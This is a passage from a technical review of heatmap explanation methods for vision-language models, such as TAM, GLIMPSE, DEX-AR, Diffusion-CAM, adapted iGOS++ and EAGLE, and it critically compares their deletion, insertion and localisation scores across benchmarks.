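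#### Overlap with named objects

Li and colleagues scored the maps against outlines that people had drawn around objects. For each noun that names an outlined object, they turned the map into a region with an automatic threshold and computed the overlap, which is the area shared by the region and the outline divided by the total area they cover together. For function words such as "is" and "the", they measured how much of the map stayed below the threshold, assuming that these maps should be blank. The combined measure is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

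On 5,000 pictures from COCO Caption, a standard captioning dataset, the scores for Qwen2-VL-2B were:

| Version | Object words (%) | Function words (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| With subtraction | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| With noise filter | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| With both (TAM) | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

The subtraction alone barely improves the maps of object words. It mostly darkens the maps of function words, and a metric can easily reward this too much, because a blank map gets a perfect score for function words. The two steps together improve the object maps by about six points, which accounts for most of the rise in the combined measure. The choice of filter matters less, since the combined score was still 38.16 with an ordinary Gaussian blur.

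TAM's lead also depends on the dataset. On GranDf, whose captions are longer, the combined score rose only from 27.74 to 30.83, and the overlap for object words rose by less than one point. On COCO Caption, TAM raised the combined score by 5.5 to 11.0 points for each of the seven VLMs that Li and colleagues tried.

An overlap of 27% is modest, but the other methods did worse. Grad-CAM++ reached 19.5% for object words, LayerCAM 11.4% and the model's raw attention weights 8.2%. TAM is also more practical because it needs neither a backward pass nor attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't store.

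All of these measure plausibility. Li and colleagues chose them because they think tests that mask the image are invalid for generated text. The scores show that TAM is good at finding the objects a caption names.

### Combining gradients with attention

Attention weights avoid the zero-gradient problem. In every layer, including the last, the weight from the answer's position to a visual token controls how much information passes between them, so changing it can change the logit. A large weight alone shows only that information passes. The gradient shows whether increasing the weight would raise the target score, so several methods multiply the weight by its gradient or use one to filter the other.

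#### Attention-guided maps for charts

Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, apply this idea to questions about charts. They multiply each attention weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and add up the results over a layer's attention heads, which compute separate attention weights in parallel. The user can choose one layer or add up several. Each word of the question has its own map, so the user can compare the map for "Japan" with the map for "speed".

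Dong and Crisan tested four open models on a bar chart of internet speeds. All four linked "Japan" to the printed label, but only ChartGemma, a model trained for chart questions, also highlighted Japan's bar. It was also the only one to give the right speed. In other cases, the heatmap did not match the answer. When asked which city's metro had the most stations, ChartGemma answered Beijing, although its heatmap was brightest on Shanghai, the correct answer. Dong and Crisan interpret this as an error the model made after finding the right place.

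In one of their examples, ChartGemma failed to work out how much the price of oil rose between April and August. When they rewrote the question as steps, asking the model to find each price and subtract, the maps showed more weight on those two points and the model answered correctly. The result is suggestive, but it is one example, and the new wording could have improved the arithmetic as well as the search for the points.

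The target score makes the maps difficult to interpret. As printed, it adds up the highest logit at every input position, including the visual tokens and every word of the question. Only the last position predicts the first word of the answer. The map for "Japan" may therefore partly explain which word the model expected after "Japan" in the question. Dong and Crisan also had to pick representative maps from many words and layers, and they acknowledge that reading such maps can be more art than science.

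#### GLIMPSE

Shen's method, GLIMPSE, also multiplies attention by positive gradients, but it traces influence through all the layers. Within a layer, it gives more weight to heads that attend to positions where the gradient is high. It then builds up a table, layer by layer, of how much each token influences every other token, giving more weight to deeper layers and to layers with large gradients. Finally, it combines the maps for the generated tokens into one heatmap for the answer.

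Shen tested it on Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 32 billion parameters, using the same collection of human attention maps as the Grad-CAM paper. For the deletion and insertion tests, Shen altered only the top-ranked patches, up to 30% of the image:

| Method | Correlation with human attention | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM, final layer | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
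| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention map | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

TMME, an earlier method that GLIMPSE builds on, did much worse when it used all the layers (a correlation of −0.153) because noise from the early layers accumulated. GLIMPSE has to favour deep layers for the same reason. When it didn't, its maps agreed with human attention less than random maps would.

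This preference for deep layers seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the visual tokens matter mainly in the early and middle layers. The two results may be compatible, because GLIMPSE also tracks influence between text positions, and a deep layer can pass on visual information that reached the text earlier. But Shen chose the strength of the preference by how well the maps agreed with people, so it may partly reflect what looks plausible to them.

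The near-zero correlation is weak evidence about Grad-CAM in general, because Shen applied it at the final layer, where the gradient at the visual positions is zero or, just before the last attention step, reflects only what that step passes on. Li and colleagues use the name Grad-CAM for the map of output weights, which was the best of the older methods on COCO Caption. Two papers can report very different results for "Grad-CAM" on VLMs because they ran different procedures.

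Most surprisingly, human attention maps (last row of the table), which show where people looked, did better on both deletion and insertion than any method that used the network. This suggests that for these questions the model relied largely on the regions people use. The maps' smooth, compact shape may also have helped in the insertion test.

#### DEX-AR

*DEX-AR* uses the gradients of the attention weights without multiplying them by the weights. Its main change is to give every layer its own target score. It applies the output weights to the features at the last position after each layer, as if that layer were the final one. It then takes the gradient of the resulting logit with respect to that layer's attention weights. The gradient passes back through only one layer, which avoids the noise that builds up over many layers. However, the maps from early layers reflect a provisional prediction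 that later layers may change.

Each attention head gets a weight equal to its largest gradient on a visual token minus its largest gradient on a text token, or zero if the difference is negative. A head with values of 0.8 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.5, while a head with the values reversed gets zero. Using the largest value instead of the average prevents a bias towards large objects. A tennis ball covers few visual tokens, so its gradients would barely affect an average over the whole picture.

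To test the maps, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. They used the dataset's answer instead of the model's own, so when the model is wrong, the test measures support for words the model did not write. The score is the area under the perplexity curve. Perplexity rises as the answer becomes less likely, so a higher score is better. On ImageNet photographs with BakLLaVA, a relative of LLaVA, DEX-AR scored 18.1 and the next best method, integrated gradients, scored 13.5.

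The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. With LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR scored 2.31 on ImageNet, while raw attention scored 2.17. On VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about pictures, DEX-AR scored 0.93 and Grad-CAM scored 0.91. Many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, to which the model may assign a high probability even when much of the picture is missing.

DEX-AR also located objects better on most models. On LLaVA-1.5, its overlap with outlined objects was 36.3%, compared with 28.9% for Grad-CAM. The exception was PaliGemma, in which visual and text tokens attend to each other. On that model, 20.4% of DEX-AR's heat fell on the objects, compared with 27.0% for Grad-CAM.

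The researchers tested the filter for grammar words on constructed answers such as "I see a dog as well as a ball", where they knew which words were filler. Without filtering, 45% of the heat belonged to the words that named objects. Filtering heads raised this to 63%, filtering words to 92.5%, and doing both to 95%. This test is easy because the filler phrases are fixed, whereas real answers contain many words that depend partly on the picture and partly on the text.

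### Models that fill in all the words together

Some recent VLMs generate text by diffusion rather than from left to right. They start with a response made of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, predicting all the positions in parallel. A word can then depend on words that come after it, and the model doesn't produce it in any single step. *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li et al., 2026) adapts Grad-CAM to such models.

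The first problem is choosing which round to take the features from. Zuo and colleagues require a round in which the network's features still include all the visual tokens. In LaViDa, the diffusion VLM they describe in most detail, only the first round meets this requirement. They add up the logits of the chosen answer tokens in the finished response, take the gradient of this sum at the visual positions in that round, and combine the features as in Grad-CAM.

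They then clean the heatmap in four steps. The first uses a filter like TAM's to remove isolated spots, with a larger window when the map is noisy. The second smooths only the weaker parts of the map, and the third dims the background. The fourth subtracts heat associated with repeated words, on the assumption that words such as "a" and "the" repeat while nouns usually don't. That assumption would fail for a description that repeats a noun such as "dog".

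On COCO Caption, the overlap with outlined objects was 30.1% for Diffusion-CAM, 20.0% for LLaVA-CAM, 19.9% for Grad-CAM and 15.2% for TAM, which had led in its own paper. As printed, the overlap score uses only the outlined object that best matches the heatmap, so a map can score well by highlighting an object that has little to do with the words it is meant to explain.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the cleaning. Before the four cleaning steps, the adapted map had an overlap of 20.1%, almost the same as LLaVA-CAM. Cleaning makes a map more compact and its background darker, which directly raises its scores on these measures. It may make the heatmap easier to read, but it adds no information about the model. Zuo and colleagues report no deletion or insertion scores, which could show whether the cleaned maps are more faithful.

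The choice of layer mattered as much as the cleaning. Zuo and colleagues measured contrast, the average heat inside the outlined objects divided by the average heat outside them. Between layer 10 and layer 29, it fell from 2.18 to 1.00 for LLaVA-CAM and from 2.58 to 1.03 for Diffusion-CAM. At layer 29, the objects were hardly brighter than the background even after all four cleaning steps.

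## iGOS++ adapted to vision-language models

Mask optimisation changes the image directly, so it doesn't require choosing a layer or matching visual tokens to image locations. It needs only a target score and the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. This makes it suitable for VLMs with several encoders or resolutions, and Xing and colleagues chose iGOS++ as their starting point. Their target score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the selected tokens. They simplified the optimisation because it converged poorly and each step on a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute.

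### One mask and a fading penalty

The original iGOS++ searches for a deletion mask and an insertion mask and multiplies them. The adapted version uses a single mask $m$ for both purposes and minimises

$$f\big(\Phi(I, m)\big) - f\big(\Phi(I, 1 - m)\big) + \lambda_1 \|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 e^{-\gamma t} \|1 - m\|_2 + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{BTV}(m)$$

As before, a mask value of 0 marks an important pixel, and $\Phi$ blends the image with the reference image. The two score terms favour a mask if removing the marked region lowers the target score and showing only that region keeps it high. The size penalty has weight $\lambda_1 = 1$, and bilateral total variation, a smoothness penalty that is weaker at edges in the image, has weight $\lambda_3 = 10$.

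The remaining term is new. Its weight starts at $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and shrinks as the iteration number $t$ grows. This approach, called graduated non-convexity, starts with an easier problem and gradually turns it into the real one. For example, the function $x^4 - 2x^2$ has two valleys, at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, with a hump between them. Adding $2x^2$ removes the hump and leaves $x^4$, which has a single valley at 0. As the added term fades, the lowest point moves gradually from 0 into one of the original valleys. The method can lead to a good minimum this way, but it doesn't guarantee one.

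This works because a squared term curves upwards everywhere, but the formula in the paper has no square. An unsquared norm grows at a constant rate along any straight line away from a mask of ones, as the size penalty does, so it can't cancel a hump in those directions. If the code follows the formula, the new term is closer to an extra size penalty that fades.

Its measured benefit is small. Without it, the insertion score minus the deletion score for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.445 to 0.413 on MMVP and from 0.661 to 0.658 on MMStar, but rose from 0.563 to 0.567 on CV-Bench. Too large a weight, $\lambda_2 = 1$, reduced the differences to 0.191, 0.426 and 0.361 respectively. These results support Chen and colleagues' description of the adapted method as sensitive to its parameters. Xing and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 on the same three datasets that they used to compare methods.

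Using log-probabilities changes the balance between removal and preservation. In the original iGOS++ experiments, the score was a class probability, so neither removal nor preservation could gain more than 1. A log-probability can't exceed 0 but can fall without limit. Lowering a token's probability from 0.80 to 0.05 reduces its log-probability by 2.77, and lowering it from 0.05 to 0.003 reduces the log-probability by another 2.81. The search can therefore keep gaining from removal long after the masked image has stopped supporting the answer.

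### Integrated gradients in the released code

Xing and colleagues don't mention integrated gradients in their description of the method, but their code appears to keep them. The example command published with the code sets 10 integrated-gradient steps, 5 iterations and a mask of 32 by 32 cells, which is slightly finer than the 24 by 24 grid of visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5. The command also sets a momentum value, which suggests that the search uses momentum instead of the slow line search of the original iGOS++.

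The adapted method needs about 100 gradient computations per image, because it uses two score terms, 10 integrated-gradient steps and 5 iterations. The classifier example in the iGOS++ code published by Lawsonty and colleagues needs about 1,600, with four score terms, 20 steps and 20 iterations.

The new penalty has only five iterations to fade. At the decay rate of 0.2 given in the paper's appendix, it would still have 37% of its initial weight at the end. The example command sets a parameter called gamma to 1.0. If this is the decay rate, less than 1% would remain. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two values.

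### What the second mask was worth

On ResNet-50 at 28 by 28 cells, Khorram and colleagues had found one mask much worse than the full method, with an insertion score minus deletion score of 0.307 instead of 0.636. Xing and colleagues made a similar comparison on LLaVA-1.5 and found a much smaller difference:

| Questions | Deletion, one mask | Deletion, two masks | Insertion, one mask | Insertion, two masks |
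|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 0.366 | 0.373 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| MMStar | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| CV-Bench | 0.402 | 0.383 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

Two masks did better on every measure except deletion on MMVP, but they took 19.1 seconds per sample instead of 7.4. Xing and colleagues decided the gain was not worth the extra time. That is reasonable for someone who needs thousands of heatmaps, but someone investigating a single surprising answer could easily wait another 12 seconds.

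It isn't clear why one mask works so much better here than it did on ResNet-50. The fading penalty can't be the main reason, because a single mask without the penalty still did almost as well as two masks on MMStar and CV-Bench. The target score, the optimiser and the number of iterations all differ between the two studies, and no published experiment varies them separately.

### Several encoders and several resolutions

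Cambrian, one of the VLMs in the study, passes each picture through four encoders and combines their features. Xing and colleagues apply one mask to the picture before it reaches the encoders. If each encoder had its own mask, the search could remove a dog from one encoder's input but leave it in another's, and the inputs together would not correspond to any single picture. Because the encoders share a mask, the heatmap can't show which of them supplied the evidence.

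LLaVA-OneVision takes in pictures at several resolutions and cuts each one into crops whose number and size depend on its original resolution. The usual code for this relies on image-processing libraries that gradients can't pass through, so Xing and colleagues rewrote the cropping as tensor operations, the kind of arithmetic the network itself uses. Gradients can then pass from the answer through the crops to the mask, and a region that the mask hides is hidden in every crop that contains it.

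These changes let the method work on very different VLMs, as long as the user can run a backward pass through the whole model. That rules out commercial models that accept images and return only text.

### Scores against older methods

The main experiment used LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, each with seven billion parameters, and Cambrian, with eight billion. The questions came from MMVP, MMStar, CV-Bench and LLaVA-Bench, the last of which already consists of open-ended questions. Xing and colleagues used only the questions that passed their filter for dependence on the image, about 105 from MMVP, 705 from MMStar and 900 from CV-Bench.

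They rescaled each score so that the reference image gets 0 and the original image gets 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\text{reference}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the score is 0.8 with the original image, 0.2 with the reference image and 0.5 with a masked image, the masked image's rescaled score is 0.5. The filtering was necessary because, if the original and reference scores were 0.30 and 0.28, a chance variation of 0.02 would move the rescaled score from 0 to 1. The results therefore apply only to questions where the image makes a clear difference.

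The comparison included Grad-CAM and two methods designed for transformers. T-MM combines attention weights with their gradients. IIA, introduced in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, 2023), extends integrated gradients to the network's internal features. Neither T-MM nor IIA works on Cambrian, because one of its encoders is a convolutional network.

On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, the adapted iGOS++ scored 0.366 for deletion and 0.811 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.679 and 0.441. The insertion score minus the deletion score for every combination was:

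| Model | Method | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Grad-CAM | −0.238 | −0.317 | −0.064 | −0.306 |
| | T-MM | −0.360 | −0.586 | −0.408 | −0.430 |
| | IIA | 0.404 | 0.537 | 0.427 | 0.453 |
| | Adapted iGOS++ | 0.445 | 0.661 | 0.563 | 0.506 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Grad-CAM | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.119 | 0.215 |
| | T-MM | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
| | IIA | −0.025 | −0.043 | −0.107 | 0.071 |
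| | Adapted iGOS++ | 0.473 | 0.553 | 0.629 | 0.502 |
| Cambrian | Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.265 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| | Adapted iGOS++ | 0.282 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.414 |

The adapted iGOS++ did best in every comparison, but on LLaVA-1.5 Grad-CAM and T-MM did much worse than a random ranking of pixels, which would score about zero. Reversing a ranking swaps its deletion and insertion scores, because deleting the lowest-ranked pixels produces the same pictures as inserting the highest-ranked ones. On MMStar, a reversed T-MM heatmap would therefore have scored 0.283 for deletion and 0.869 for insertion. That is better overall than IIA and not far behind the adapted iGOS++ (0.292 and 0.953).

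So T-MM's heatmaps contained a lot of information about LLaVA-1.5, but with the ranking of patches reversed. Perhaps the vectors for background patches carry information about the rest of the picture, so heat lands on patches whose own pixels don't matter. The methods may also have been applied incorrectly, and the paper doesn't specify which layer was used for Grad-CAM. Either way, beating these two baselines on LLaVA-1.5 is weak evidence for the adapted method. IIA is the stronger baseline there, and the adapted method beats it by between 0.041 (on MMVP) and 0.136 (on CV-Bench).

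The lead is much larger on LLaVA-OneVision, where IIA did about as well as a random ranking. But the adapted method has an advantage that the others lack, because it optimises removal and preservation against a blurred picture, which is almost what the tests measure. Xing and colleagues didn't include RISE or any other method that works by altering the picture, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes from their particular search. When Chen and colleagues later ran the method on MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, scoring all the tokens of the answer, its insertion and deletion scores differed by only 0.002.

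### Blurred, blank and noisy reference images

Xing and colleagues wanted a reference image that contains little visual information but still resembles an ordinary photograph, so that the mask doesn't introduce artifacts. They compared a blurred copy of the picture with a blank image and with random noise, using LLaVA-1.5:

| Questions and test | Blurred | Blank | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, deletion | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.381 |
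| MMVP, insertion | 0.811 | 0.644 | 0.696 |
| MMStar, deletion | 0.292 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| MMStar, insertion | 0.953 | 0.805 | 0.838 |
| CV-Bench, deletion | 0.402 | 0.403 | 0.392 |
| CV-Bench, insertion | 0.965 | 0.837 | 0.884 |

The choice hardly affects deletion, and noise did slightly better than blur on CV-Bench. Nearly all of blur's advantage is in insertion, where it led by 0.08 to 0.17.

That advantage doesn't show that blur produces more faithful heatmaps. The paper doesn't say which filling the tests used, and either choice could have favoured blur. If each heatmap was tested with its own reference image, the insertion test was probably easier with blur, since a blurred photograph already has the right colours and layout and a few sharp patches may be enough to complete it. If all the tests used blur, the heatmaps made with blur benefited from being tested under the conditions they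 were optimised for.

Blur also leaves some evidence in place. Suppose the question is what colour the sky is. A heavily blurred photograph still has a blue area at the top, so the probability of "blue" may barely fall. The token-selection rule would then drop the word, even though the model got it from the picture. With a blank reference image, the rule would probably keep it.

### How much the answers depend on the image

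Xing and colleagues used their method to study where VLMs look, but one of their most useful findings doesn't involve heatmaps at all. LLaVA-1.5 is not the only model whose answers sometimes barely depend on the image. The share of answers that lost less than 30% of their probability when the image was fully blurred was:

| Model | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.3% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
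| LLaVA-OneVision | 16.3% | 4.7% | 13.6% |
| Cambrian | 3.3% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

The probability fell by more than 70% for about 90% of Cambrian's answers on MMVP and MMStar and for 97% of its answers on CV-Bench, but for only 58% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on MMVP.

This finding doesn't depend on the heatmaps being accurate. However, small changes add up over a long answer, so part of Cambrian's apparent reliance on the image could come from writing more. Xing and colleagues observe that Cambrian tends to include more information in its answers, but they don't report the lengths.

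*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) also measures dependence by changing the image while keeping the question and answer fixed. For one description of a cat, an early training stage of LLaVA-1.5 gave a value of 0.923 with a matching picture, 0.409 with a cat of the wrong colour and −0.520 with a dog. The difference in each token's loss with and without the image was close to zero for "a", "of", "the" and the word ending "ize". This agrees with what Xing and colleagues saw in the answer about Leonardo da Vinci.

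### Right answers and plausible heatmaps

Xing and colleagues then picked 100 samples at random and judged whether each answer was correct and whether the heatmap highlighted a region a person would consider relevant. They sorted the questions into five kinds: spatial, attribute, counting, global context and reasoning.

All three models tended to give correct answers with plausible heatmaps on questions about the global context. On spatial and reasoning questions, they often got the answer wrong even when the heatmap highlighted the right place. LLaVA-1.5 found the relevant region less often than the others. LLaVA-OneVision had the most plausible heatmaps for most kinds of question, but this did not always make it more accurate. Cambrian did well at counting, although its heatmaps often covered regions that made little sense to a person.

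The conclusion that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a VLM's visual understanding depends heavily on faithful heatmaps. If a model counts correctly while the heatmap highlights the wrong objects, the model may have used the wrong evidence, or the search may have produced a bad mask. Lawsonty and colleagues warn that iGOS++ works poorly when a classifier makes a wrong prediction, so an implausible heatmap for a wrong answer could also reflect either problem. The judgements were also subjective, and the paper doesn't report how many people made them or how far they agreed. The 100 samples were split among five categories, an average of only 20 each, so a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

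In the paper's appendix, a comparison with human attention makes the heatmaps look less plausible. On questions with records of where people looked, the overlap was only 0.010 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.012 for LLaVA-OneVision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlations were −0.201 and −0.195, so the heatmaps agreed with people less than random maps would. Small, sparse masks could explain the low overlap but not the negative correlations.

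Xing and colleagues reply, correctly, that a model need not rely on the image regions people look at. But in Shen's experiment with Qwen2.5-VL, which used the same human records, the human attention maps had better deletion and insertion scores than any method that used the network. If LLaVA-1.5 relies on similar regions, a faithful heatmap should correlate positively with human attention. Nobody has published deletion and insertion scores for the human maps on LLaVA-1.5.

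Individual heatmaps can still suggest useful hypotheses. When asked about the colour of a flower, LLaVA-OneVision answered "yellow", and its heatmap highlighted the pistil in the centre instead of the petals. This explanation is convincing, and recolouring the pistil and asking again would be an easy way to check it, but the paper doesn't report such a check.

### Vision encoders and the size of the language model

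Xing and colleagues conclude from the heatmaps that Cambrian combines information from the whole picture, while LLaVA-OneVision concentrates on specific regions. They call these behaviours "compositional" and "disjunctive", terms taken from Jiang and colleagues. But Jiang and colleagues based the distinction on how many subsets of patches kept the classifier's confidence high, and a single heatmap can't replace those counts. A disjunctive model that can recognise a scene from any of several regions may also produce a broad heatmap, because the removal term has to cover all of them.

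The most general claim in the paper is that the vision architecture affects where a VLM looks but the size of the language model doesn't. Xing and colleagues compared models with different language models and similar vision parts, and models with the same language model and different vision parts. The deletion and insertion scores on MMVP were:

| Model | Language model | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
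| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Qwen2 0.5B | 0.313 | 0.792 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2 7B | 0.305 | 0.778 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Qwen2 72B | 0.304 | 0.754 |
| Cambrian 3B | Phi-3 3.8B | 0.424 | 0.664 |
| Cambrian 8B | LLaMA3 8B | 0.375 | 0.657 |
| Cambrian 13B | Vicuna-1.5 13B | 0.415 | 0.692 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna-1.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.811 |
| Mini-Gemini 7B | Vicuna-1.5 7B | 0.474 | 0.669 |
| Mini-Gemini 7B HD | Vicuna-1.5 7B | 0.478 | 0.661 |
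| Mini-Gemini 13B | Vicuna-1.5 13B | 0.473 | 0.674 |
| Mini-Gemini 13B HD | Vicuna-1.5 13B | 0.471 | 0.671 |

A significance test gave p = 0.0008 for vision architecture and p = 0.121 for language model size. In the example pictures, LLaVA-OneVision's heatmaps also had similar shapes across the model's three sizes, while the wording of the answers changed.

The LLaVA-OneVision rows give the clearest evidence about the effect of size, because their language models belong to one family and the largest has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. Cambrian's three versions use language models from three different families, so differences between them may not be due to size. This test didn't detect an effect of size (p = 0.121), but there may still be one.

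The small p-value makes the evidence about vision architecture look stronger than it is. The HD versions of Mini-Gemini use higher-resolution images and an additional encoder, but they score within 0.008 of the ordinary versions. The large differences are between LLaVA-1.5, Mini-Gemini and Cambrian, which come from separate projects and differ in their training as well as their encoders.

The scores are also an indirect measure of which parts of a picture a model relies on. Two models could rely on opposite corners of a picture and have identical deletion and insertion scores, or rely on the same object and have different scores because one is less affected by missing pixels. The paper doesn't name the significance test or say whether it compared these scores or the heatmaps. Correlating two models' heatmaps on the same pictures would be a more direct test, but a difference between heatmaps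 would reflect a difference between models only if the search gave stable results for each model.

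## LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++ as baselines against region search

Region search cuts a picture into pieces and tests which combinations make the model's answer more or less likely, without using gradients. In published comparisons, it beats LLaVA-CAM and the adapted iGOS++ by wide margins on deletion and insertion tests. It is less clear how much better its heatmaps are, because region search optimises almost exactly what these tests measure, and because iGOS++ scores far worse in these comparisons than in the study that adapted it to VLMs.

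### Ranking the pieces one at a time

EAGLE, the method of Chen and colleagues, cuts the picture into about 64 pieces with SLICO, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It then gives every set of pieces $S$ a value:

$$F(S) = \sum_t p_t(S) + \sum_t \big(1 - p_t(V \setminus S)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of all pieces, and $p_t(S)$ is the probability of token $t$ of the original answer when only the pieces in $S$ are visible. The first sum, the insight score, is high if the pieces are sufficient for the answer. The second, the necessity score, is high if the answer becomes unlikely without them.

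There are too many possible sets to test them all, so EAGLE ranks the pieces greedily. It starts with the piece that has the highest value alone, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining piece gives the set the highest value. The heatmap shows how much the value rose when each piece was added. Ranking 64 pieces takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials. Each trial needs one forward pass for each of the two scores, or about 4,160 passes in total. Doubling the number of pieces would roughly quadruple the number of passes.

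The necessity score helps when pieces matter only in combination. Suppose a picture has three pieces, the two halves of a dog and some grass. The word "dog" has a probability of 0.9 if both halves are visible. Otherwise, its probability is 0.2 if the grass is visible and 0.1 if it isn't. The insight score alone ranks the grass first, at 0.2 against 0.1 for either half of the dog. Adding the necessity score gives each half $0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9$ and the grass only $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, so the dog comes first.

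On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.241 for the full method, 0.173 with insight alone and 0.156 with necessity alone. The number of pieces mattered much less. With 36 pieces, the difference was still 0.228, and the method needed only about a third as many trials.

### Results on whole answers

Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with LLaVA-CAM and the adapted iGOS++ on four open VLMs. The models wrote captions of at most 20 words for COCO photographs and answered questions from MMVP. The score was the average probability of all the tokens in the answer. For captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE scored 0.701 for insertion and 0.460 for deletion, compared with 0.560 and 0.507 for iGOS++ and 0.561 and 0.546 for LLaVA-CAM. The insertion score minus the deletion score for every combination was:

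| Task | Model | LLaVA-CAM | iGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | LLaVA-1.5 7B | −0.002 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −0.058 | 0.044 | 0.213 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.241 |
| | InternVL3.5 4B | −0.012 | 0.055 | 0.302 |
| MMVP questions | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −0.003 | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
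| | InternVL3.5 4B | −0.011 | 0.012 | 0.123 |

If both tests fill the gaps in the same way, LLaVA-CAM performs about as well as a random ranking throughout, and iGOS++ is only slightly better. An improvement of a few percent over LLaVA-CAM would therefore mean little, though newer papers might report it as progress.

All the differences are smaller on MMVP, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its answers relying more on reasoning and the language prior. EAGLE's lead widens when only the sensitive tokens, which depend clearly on the image, are counted. For captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the difference rises to 0.335 for EAGLE but only to 0.078 for iGOS++ and 0.026 for LLaVA-CAM.

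### Results on single words

Chen and colleagues also explained individual object words in the captions, which let them include TAM, a method that explains one token at a time. Besides deletion and insertion, they used the pointing game, which counts a hit if the heatmap's peak falls inside a box around the named object. In a stricter version, the peak must fall inside the object's exact outline.

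| Model | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Peak in box | Peak in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.406 | 0.404 | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| | TAM | 0.386 | 0.416 | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| | iGOS++ | 0.409 | 0.381 | 66.2% | 55.8% |
| | EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 80.5% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| | TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 53.7% | 40.6% |
| | iGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67.3% | 59.6% |
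| | EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 77.9% | 73.8% |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, iGOS++ located objects better than TAM but had worse deletion and insertion scores, so its heatmaps were apparently more plausible but less faithful. Chen and colleagues suggest that iGOS++ locates objects well because its maps cover too much of the picture. This is doubtful because the location score counts only the highest point of each map, so broad coverage would help only if many pixels tied for the maximum.

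The LLaVA-1.5 result is harder to understand. The iGOS++ heatmaps peaked on the named object in two thirds of cases, yet removing pixels in the order the heatmaps ranked them was hardly better than removing them at random. Perhaps the peak was right and the rest of the ranking was mostly noise.

### Two very different scores for iGOS++

Xing and colleagues tested the adapted iGOS++ on MMVP with LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that its insertion score exceeded its deletion score by 0.445. Chen and colleagues report 0.772 for insertion and 0.770 for deletion, a difference of 0.002.

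The two groups' results differ partly because they measured different things. Xing and colleagues filtered the MMVP questions for dependence on the image, which left only 35% of them. If the difference had been zero on the other 65%, the average over the full benchmark would have been about $0.35 \times 0.445 = 0.16$.

Rescaling could account for much of the rest. Xing and colleagues rescaled their scores, while Chen and colleagues used plain probabilities averaged over all tokens. Suppose the average is 0.80 with the full image and 0.70 without it, because most words are easy to predict from the text. A difference of 0.445 on the rescaled measure would then be 0.045 in plain probability, or about 0.016 when spread over all questions.

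These choices can make any method's score look small, but they can't explain why iGOS++ scored so far below EAGLE on the same questions. EAGLE scored 0.049 on those questions, about 25 times the score of iGOS++. On the sensitive tokens, which leave out most of the easy words, EAGLE scored 0.184 and iGOS++ 0.004. The order in which pieces appeared therefore did affect the answers, and the iGOS++ heatmaps captured almost none of that effect.

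The settings may have been unsuitable, since the method is sensitive to its parameters. But none of the poor settings that Xing and colleagues tried on LLaVA-1.5 brought their measure close to zero. The lowest difference on MMVP was 0.191, and even a fading penalty 100 times the default gave 0.222.

The reported running times and memory use also suggest that the two groups ran the method differently. Chen and colleagues needed 34.8 seconds per MMVP question on LLaVA-1.5, while Xing and colleagues needed 7.4, although different hardware could account for this. The memory use is harder to explain. iGOS++ used 93 GB on MMVP but only 48 GB on COCO captions with the same model, and image size shouldn't matter because LLaVA-1.5 uses the same number of visual tokens for every picture.

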